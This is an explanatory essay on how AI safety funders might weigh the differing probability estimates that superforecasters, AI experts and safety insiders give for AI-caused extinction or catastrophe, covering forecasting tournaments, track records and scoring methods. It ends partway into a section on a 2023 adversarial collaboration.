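# What AI safety funders should do when forecasters and AI risk specialists disagree about the risk

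## The two sets of estimates and the decision they bear on

AI safety funders, which include philanthropic foundations and governments, pay for research and policy work meant to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of their money goes toward reducing harms that already occur, and some toward reducing the risk that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. How much they should spend on that risk depends partly on how likely such an outcome is, and the people who have thought hardest about that likelihood disagree.

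The two groups that matter most to the dispute are superforecasters and AI safety insiders. Superforecasters are generalists selected by researchers for their accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost next year. AI safety insiders work on catastrophic AI risk or belong to the community that funds and studies it. In 2022, superforecasters and a panel of AI experts, some of them from that community, estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the two groups' median estimates differed by a factor of eight. A smaller study in 2023 recruited people because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics in that study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, a difference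 of more than 160 times.

Funders can't wait for the answer, because the long-range questions resolve in 2100 and the grants go out this year. They also can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability, since any split of a budget between AI and other causes makes sense only given some view of the risk. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 study, makes a similar point in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He observes that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume these risks are big enough to matter, but rarely state the probability they start from.

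### Probabilities, medians and the next dollar

For an event that can happen only once, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who puts AI-caused extinction at 3% thinks it is about as likely as drawing one of three marked balls from a bag of a hundred. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). A probability of 3% is 3 to 97, or roughly 1 to 32; 0.38% is about 1 to 262; and 25% is 1 to 3.

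Asking for a probability in odds instead of as a percentage can change people's answers enormously, even though the two scales nearly coincide at the low end. When the organisers of the 2022 study asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked in odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of about a million. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that superforecasters and experts are less susceptible than the public. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large.

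Researchers usually summarize a group's forecasts by the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. A few high answers can pull the mean far above it. On extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' final median in the 2022 study was 0.0001%. In the first round, one superforecaster had answered 21.9%. Averaged over 89 people, that answer alone would lift the mean to about 0.25%, some 2,500 times the final median, even if everyone else had answered zero. Neither summary is wrong, but a funder who hears that "superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" should keep in mind that this figure is a median and that about half the group gave higher answers.

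Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Take an invented grant of $10 million that removes one thousandth of whatever risk of AI-caused extinction exists. With eight billion people alive, a funder at 3% expects the grant to save 0.03 × 0.001 × 8 billion lives, which is 240,000, at about $42 each. A funder at 0.38% expects about 30,000 lives, at roughly $330 each. The factor of eight passes straight through to the price. (The one-thousandth is of course also a guess, and probably a shakier one than the probability. The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born.)

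To set a budget, though, a funder needs to know the good that the next dollar does, not the average dollar. The two measures can favour different causes, and the participants in the 2022 study seem to have recognised this. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 between several catastrophic risks, and then $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything. By the end of the study, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk, but still gave the largest share of the $10,000 to AI. One explanation is that they thought AI risk was smaller than the insiders do, but also underfunded. A low estimate of the risk therefore doesn't by itself imply a smaller budget, at least not from the level of spending that these forecasters had in mind in 2022.

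### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that develops forecasting methods, ran the study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Some of the institute's other posts reverse the two figures, but Williams's count must be right because 89 superforecasters completed the survey that preceded the tournament.

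The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They had either earned the label in earlier research or finished near the top of later short-run tournaments. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields, or studied existential risk in general. The institute found many of them through organisations that work on existential risk. Twenty-nine AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI, which is a small sample given how heavily people have since relied on it.

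The tournament had four stages, which Karger describes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each now held both kinds of people, and asked for another revision.
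4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could update once more.

Participants gave reasons for their numbers at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Paying them for accuracy was harder because nobody can check a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to pay for it. For questions that reach past 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. This method assumes that people who understand others' views are also better at judging the event itself, which is unproven for horizons this long.

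In the forecasting questions, "extinction" meant that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The experts' median for catastrophe was less than six times the superforecasters', a smaller ratio than for extinction, but the gap in percentage points was much wider.

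The ratio also depends heavily on the date. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of about 37. For extinction by 2030, they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200. The factor of eight is thus the smallest of the three ratios for extinction, and the ratio is largest for the years in which a grant made today would have most of its effect.

Experts did not give higher numbers on every question. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For those causes they could start from a long historical record, which they didn't have for AI. Across all causes, the median expert in the tournament gave 6% for extinction by 2100 and 20% for catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

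Some of the disagreement over AI was about whether and when very capable systems would exist at all. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, which the organisers defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The organisers also asked how likely extinction would be if AGI did arrive by then. Among the people who answered this survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. With the horizon moved out to 2200 the figures were 3% and 7%. A ninefold gap shrinks to a little over twofold once both groups imagine the same technology and allow it enough time. (The follow-up questions defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had, so the exact ratios shouldn't bear much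 weight.)

This makes the age of the figures a problem. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters who gave low estimates mainly because they doubted the arrival of powerful AI have had a good deal to reconsider since then, more than those who gave low estimates because it would be so difficult to kill eight billion people, many of them in remote places. The median combines both groups' estimates, so it doesn't show how many forecasters relied on each reason.

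Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of argument in the tournament didn't materially change either side's views. The tournament still became a standard reference. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, adopts its forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophe, but adds that this doesn't make them correct.

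### Newer figures and a third group

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or higher.

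These respondents are clearly insiders, and most had concluded that the risk is serious before the survey. A more basic difficulty is that they answered a different question from the tournament's. Theirs doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could include pandemics or nuclear war. It also adds permanent disempowerment, which respondents understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant further chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another refused to count any future in which human preferences still have a major influence, whether or not humans as they exist today are around. So part of the 25% covers outcomes in which nobody has to die, and the size of that part can't be determined from the published answers.

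Most people who know a lot about AI are neither superforecasters nor insiders, and the best source on their views is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on whether AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is almost the same as the XPT's catastrophe question.

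This time the organisers asked for forecasts conditional on how fast AI progresses. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

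Each of these is a conditional probability, the chance of a catastrophe if a given scenario occurs. The overall risk is the sum of the risk in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives earlier forecasts from the panel that can serve as approximate weights. It puts rapid progress by 2030 at 23% and slow progress at 28%, which leaves about half for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk for 2100 is between roughly 4% and 8%.

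That range is rough for two reasons. Medians of conditional forecasts don't combine as neatly as one person's beliefs do. The weights also aren't quite probabilities, because panellists had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best description of events. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference. Still, judging by the range, the typical AI expert seems to give a higher estimate than the superforecasters of 2022 and a somewhat lower one than the XPT's AI experts.

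The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results gives no median on this question for the superforecasters who answered the same wave, though they were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about a much smaller kind of AI harm. The 2.13% figure dates from 2022, and superforecasters' views may have changed since then, so a funder who treats it as their current estimate is making an assumption.

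So there are three groups to distinguish: superforecasters, AI experts and AI safety insiders. Public argument tends to merge the last two into "the experts", which can mislead in either direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these concepts are also the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people go and learn the arguments, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which. Either way, the insiders' 25% is a poor guide to what the profession at large believes. The institute recruited the XPT's AI experts partly through existential-risk organisations, so they are a mixture of the two groups, and their 3% can't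 be treated as the estimate of either.

### Forecasters against forecasters

The superforecasters also disagree among themselves. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, estimated a 25% probability that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would take over by 2100, with thirteen members contributing. The estimate assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI systems could plan and strategize on the relevant scale. It is as high as the safety leaders' median in 2026.

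The two forecasts from forecasters differ partly because one is for takeover and the other is for extinction. If a takeover led to extinction one time in four, a 25% chance of takeover would mean about a 6% chance of extinction by that route. That would be 16 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, rather than 66 times, but still a wide disagreement between people with similar credentials.

The spread within the XPT was wider still. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about a hundred billion times the lowest, even excluding those who answered exactly zero. Two AI experts gave very low estimates, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Across superforecasters and domain experts combined, again excluding zeros, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The gap between the group medians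 gets more attention, but it is small compared with these ranges. A funder who decides to trust superforecasters still needs a reason to use their median rather than another estimate from the group.

### Which figures can stand side by side

All the figures in the table are for 2100. They are group medians, except for Samotsvety's, which is the team's combined estimate.

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
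|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | AI causes death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | None | 1% |
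| XPT experts, all fields | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 6% |
| Samotsvety (13 forecasters) | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | No catastrophe before AI capable of it | 25% |
| Sceptics, 2023 study (11 people) | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction, or a collapse of population or economy lasting a million years | 2100 | None | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 study (11 people) | April–May 2023 | Same | 2100 | None | 20% |
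| AI safety leaders (59 people) | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
| LEAP AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow progress by 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP AI experts | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |

Each pair of XPT rows can be compared directly, because both groups answered the same question in the same months. So can the two rows from 2023, but the organisers chose those 22 people because they disagreed, so the ratio between their estimates doesn't show how far apart any two larger populations are. The LEAP rows give one panel's answers under two assumptions. They can reasonably be compared with the XPT's catastrophe rows because the event is nearly identical, though the people, the year and the condition all differ.

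Comparing the safety leaders' 25% with the superforecasters' 0.38% is misleading, because the 25% is a 2026 estimate that covers any cause and includes disempowerment, while the 0.38% is a 2022 estimate for extinction by AI alone. Using the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause reduces the ratio from 66 to 25, but the estimates still differ in date and in whether they include disempowerment. A direct comparison would need the 59 safety leaders' estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, which nobody has published. The published medians for that event run from about 2% to 12%. The leaders' estimate would probably be higher, but a funder has to guess by how much.

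## How reliable each group's estimates are

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions with much nearer dates. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

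### The first 38 scored questions

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts who answered within their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

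Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That explanation is fair, but it also means that neither knowledge nor skill could improve forecasts much on a large part of the test.

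The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat trend extrapolation. A funder therefore has reason to prefer a group's median to the forecast of any single member, however persuasive. But a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, and most members of both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

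| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
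| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The scored questions don't show whether the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, or whether specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field and this happened to be right for AI.

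The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the scored questions and views on long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a funder can't simply adopt the most accurate participants' estimate of the risk.

Some of that null result probably comes from the small number of questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article on quicker ways to identify good forecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guessing. Scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which pulls a correlation towards zero even where a real link exists. The choice of questions mattered too. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) concede in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that the two groups agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing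 strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. If both groups make the same forecasts for 2030, the outcomes in 2030 won't show which group is right about 2100.

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues add that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suspect that people search more freely for confirming evidence when there is no risk that a wrong forecast will embarrass them. But the pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks that only systems far more advanced than those of 2022 are dangerous would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

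### Turning four AI results into weights

The four AI results do favour the experts, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out by how much. Suppose a funder begins with no preference and gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses: that the experts' view of AI progress is the better guide, and that the superforecasters' view is. In odds form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

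where the likelihood ratio is the probability that the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the superforecasters gave to it.

If the four results count as a single observation, the funder uses the ratio of the averages, 24.6 ÷ 9.7, or about 2.5. This moves the odds from 1:1 to 2.5:1, and the funder's weights from 50:50 to about 72:28. If the results count as four independent observations, the funder multiplies the ratios in the table's last column (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) and gets about 65. The weights are then more lopsided than 98:2, with almost no weight on the superforecasters' view of AI progress.

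The first calculation is much closer to the truth because all four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of very fast improvement, and thinks all four results will follow if it happens and none if it doesn't. The forecaster would then give 10% to each result and also 10% to all four together. Multiplying the four figures as if they were independent would give 0.01%, which is a thousand times too low.

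The organisers didn't ask for the probability of all four results together, so the exact ratio is unknown. If the results were completely dependent, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold. That is 8.6% against 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7, which gives weights of about 79:21. The results surely weren't quite that dependent, since reading a long story and proving a theorem are different skills. Counting them as two independent observations would give odds of about 8 to 1, or weights of 89:11. A funder who wants to give one group more than 90% of the weight has to argue that the results contain more independent information than that.

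These weights apply to estimates of AI progress and don't carry over to estimates of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe depends on whether very capable AI arrives and whether it then does enormous harm, and benchmark results are mainly evidence about its arrival. Median answers to the survey after the tournament suggest roughly how much that evidence could matter. Becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise a superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, while the experts' estimate on the same assumption was 6%. The remaining factor of six reflects different views of how such systems would behave and how well people could defend themselves, and none of the four results tests those views.

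The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups disagree sharply on one of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, the ratio is only 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favour, and a funder who had weighted the groups equally would shift to 52:48. Both groups think the second outcome is far more likely, and a funder would learn little from it.

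### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP, the monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters, offers a more recent comparison. In autumn 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. By the following spring, most of that difference had disappeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The organisers repeated a question from the summer of 2025, asking how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which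 roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, which reverses the earlier order. The organisers defined AGI this time as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. This implies that the superforecasters see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%), whereas the tournament's superforecasters in 2022 gave 13% by 2070. The 2022 definition was more demanding, because it covered all human labour, and the two panels aren't identical, but the different wording is unlikely to explain the whole change.

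A funder could credit the superforecasters for responding to evidence, but this revision also suggests that they had been slow to respond before. People whose beliefs already reflect the available evidence should expect their future revisions to average zero. A large revision in one direction, after several misses in that direction, is a sign of slow updating.

The revised forecasts may still have been too low. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the survey wave opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

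*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of these forecasts with events. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that steers people towards work on AI risk, and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. This background is a reason to look at which forecasts he picked, but the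 test scores don't depend on his opinions.

Early scorecards are biased against forecasters who predict later dates. If someone predicts that AI will pass a test in 2030 and it passes in 2026, the error shows at once. If it doesn't pass until 2035, the error shows only when 2030 ends. The Olympiad question in the tournament had this form, because participants forecast the year of the first gold. Leaving it out changes little, since the averages of the other three results still favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1.

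The biggest surprise was in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, AI produced a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd reports that by October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. AI researchers in general had been even less accurate, with a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, which Todd cites.

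Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and some panellists had given low figures because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. More importantly for a funder, superforecasters, experts and the public had all given similar forecasts, so the likelihood ratio between the groups is close to 1 and the solution is no reason to trust one of them over another. It does help distinguish between individual experts, because a quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter no more than 10%, a ratio of at least five to one.

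Superforecasters were still more optimistic than experts about AI's overall effect. In the eighth wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts, even though the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner. These figures don't measure how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is, since someone can expect a good outcome overall and still see a serious risk of a terrible one. But they do suggest that persuading superforecasters about the pace of AI won't by itself lead them to share the insiders' view of the danger.

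### Who joined each group, and who stayed

AI safety specialists' risk estimates are high partly because of who enters the field. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a strong reason to work on preventing it, and people who dismiss the idea don't apply. Suppose 10,000 researchers considered the arguments and only the 3% who found them most convincing took jobs in the field. Estimates in a survey of the field would then be high whether or not the arguments were any good.

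The tournament's experts were a milder case. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members fund and staff much of the work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Agreement among the experts is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached their views in different ways. This doesn't show that the experts' estimates are too high, since people also enter a field because they have correctly noticed a problem.

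Superforecasters were also selected. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Predicting that things will stay roughly as they are usually works well on geopolitical questions, as the no-change rule did on the 38 questions above. Such a tournament may therefore favour people who are slow to expect unprecedented events. That habit would help their accuracy almost every time, but would badly hurt it in the rare cases when such an event happens.

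Dropout may have changed the groups further. During the tournament, 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed did months of unfamiliar work alongside their jobs, and they may have been unusually open to strange ideas, which would push their estimates up. The busiest AI researchers may also have left first, leaving experts who knew less about the technology. The dropout rates alone don't indicate which effect was larger.

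The main criticism of the superforecasters is that they knew little about AI. One of them later recalled that many of the others had taken recent progress for more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for Olympiad gold fits that account.

The superforecasters' defenders reasonably answer that AI would have to win some kind of struggle against governments and armies to kill most of humanity, and that knowing how to train a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on that. On this view, each group knows about a different half of the question. The scored results support the complaint when it comes to predicting the arrival of powerful AI, but they don't test the superforecasters' judgement of the struggle.

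### Very small probabilities

Even a well-informed forecaster may not be able to put a reliable number on a remote possibility. Members of the public gave a median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 2% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X". This gap was nearly as large as the one described earlier for extinction from any cause. But the "1 in X" version also came with examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and these may have lowered the answers as much as the format did.

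*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals, but that "1 in X" can also confuse readers. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The article suggests giving the same figure in several formats. A funder who commissions forecasts could also ask for each estimate in several formats, and treat large inconsistencies between the answers as evidence that the estimate is unreliable.

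People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overrate them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that errors should mostly be overestimates, because someone whose true belief is 0.000001% is more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse. If so, the superforecasters' lowest figures may be too high.

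Another reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed to the tournament's definition of extinction as a population below 5,000, which means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Forecasters who pictured a loss of 99%, which would leave 80 million people alive, were estimating a more likely event and probably gave too high a number. The catastrophe question, with its threshold of 10%, doesn't have this problem, so funders have good reason to give it more weight.

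Anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen, could have raised or lowered participants' estimates. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. A participant who thought the risk was 0.01% might have given a higher number after seeing these. One who thought it was 40% might have given a lower number to avoid looking like a crank, and a forecaster who gave 22% suspected that others had done this.

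Both groups saw the same briefing and answered in percentages, so neither anchoring nor the answer format explains by itself why one median was eight times the other. These effects give more reason to doubt the level of both estimates than to doubt which group's was higher.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Short-range tournaments encourage honest forecasts by paying for accuracy. That incentive is missing for existential risk, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Betting can't supply the incentive, because a correct forecast of extinction never pays out. The tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's answers.

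*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why this method might encourage honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

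The second condition is the difficult one to meet for AI. In the tournament, two groups thought about the risk for months, and their median estimates still differed by a factor of eight. Since this work didn't bring everyone to the same number, a participant who wanted the prize had to predict what each group believed, which isn't the same as working out what is true.

The mathematics in the paper shows where honesty can fail. If the prize rewards closeness to other people's answers, the best forecast to submit is

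f = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of others) / (α + π),

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. If forecasters expect others to agree with them, the two estimates coincide and they report what they believe. But take one who believes 5%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and gives the prize and the truth equal weight. The best answer is then 2.7%, which nobody believes. The tournament avoided this trap by collecting people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others. The price was that no reward depended directly on the forecasts that everyone now quotes.

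Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with short-range questions. In June 2021, researchers recruited people online and asked them to forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned each person to one of three prize rules: 423 could win for accuracy, 428 for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and 433 by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the lottery.

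The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it works for questions about 2100. One reason is that 2100 is much further off than the end of the month. Another is that the superforecasters on the experiment's panel were competing for a prize for accuracy, so the answers that others tried to predict were tied to real events. On the long-range questions, the answers had no such tie. If everyone shares the same mistake about AI, people who predict each other's answers perfectly will repeat it.

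Tournament participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 0.09%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events, a funder should move towards the superforecasters' lower estimates. But the superforecasters may have predicted other participants' answers better than the experts did because people often assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. More than half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so a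 sceptic who made the same assumption would have scored well without any special insight. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and talk to each other a lot.

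## What structured argument between the groups has achieved

Track records can't yet show which group is right about 2100, so researchers have also tried having the two sides debate each other. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. This should expose any dispute that rests on a misunderstanding or on a fact that someone could soon check.

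### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Their journal article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

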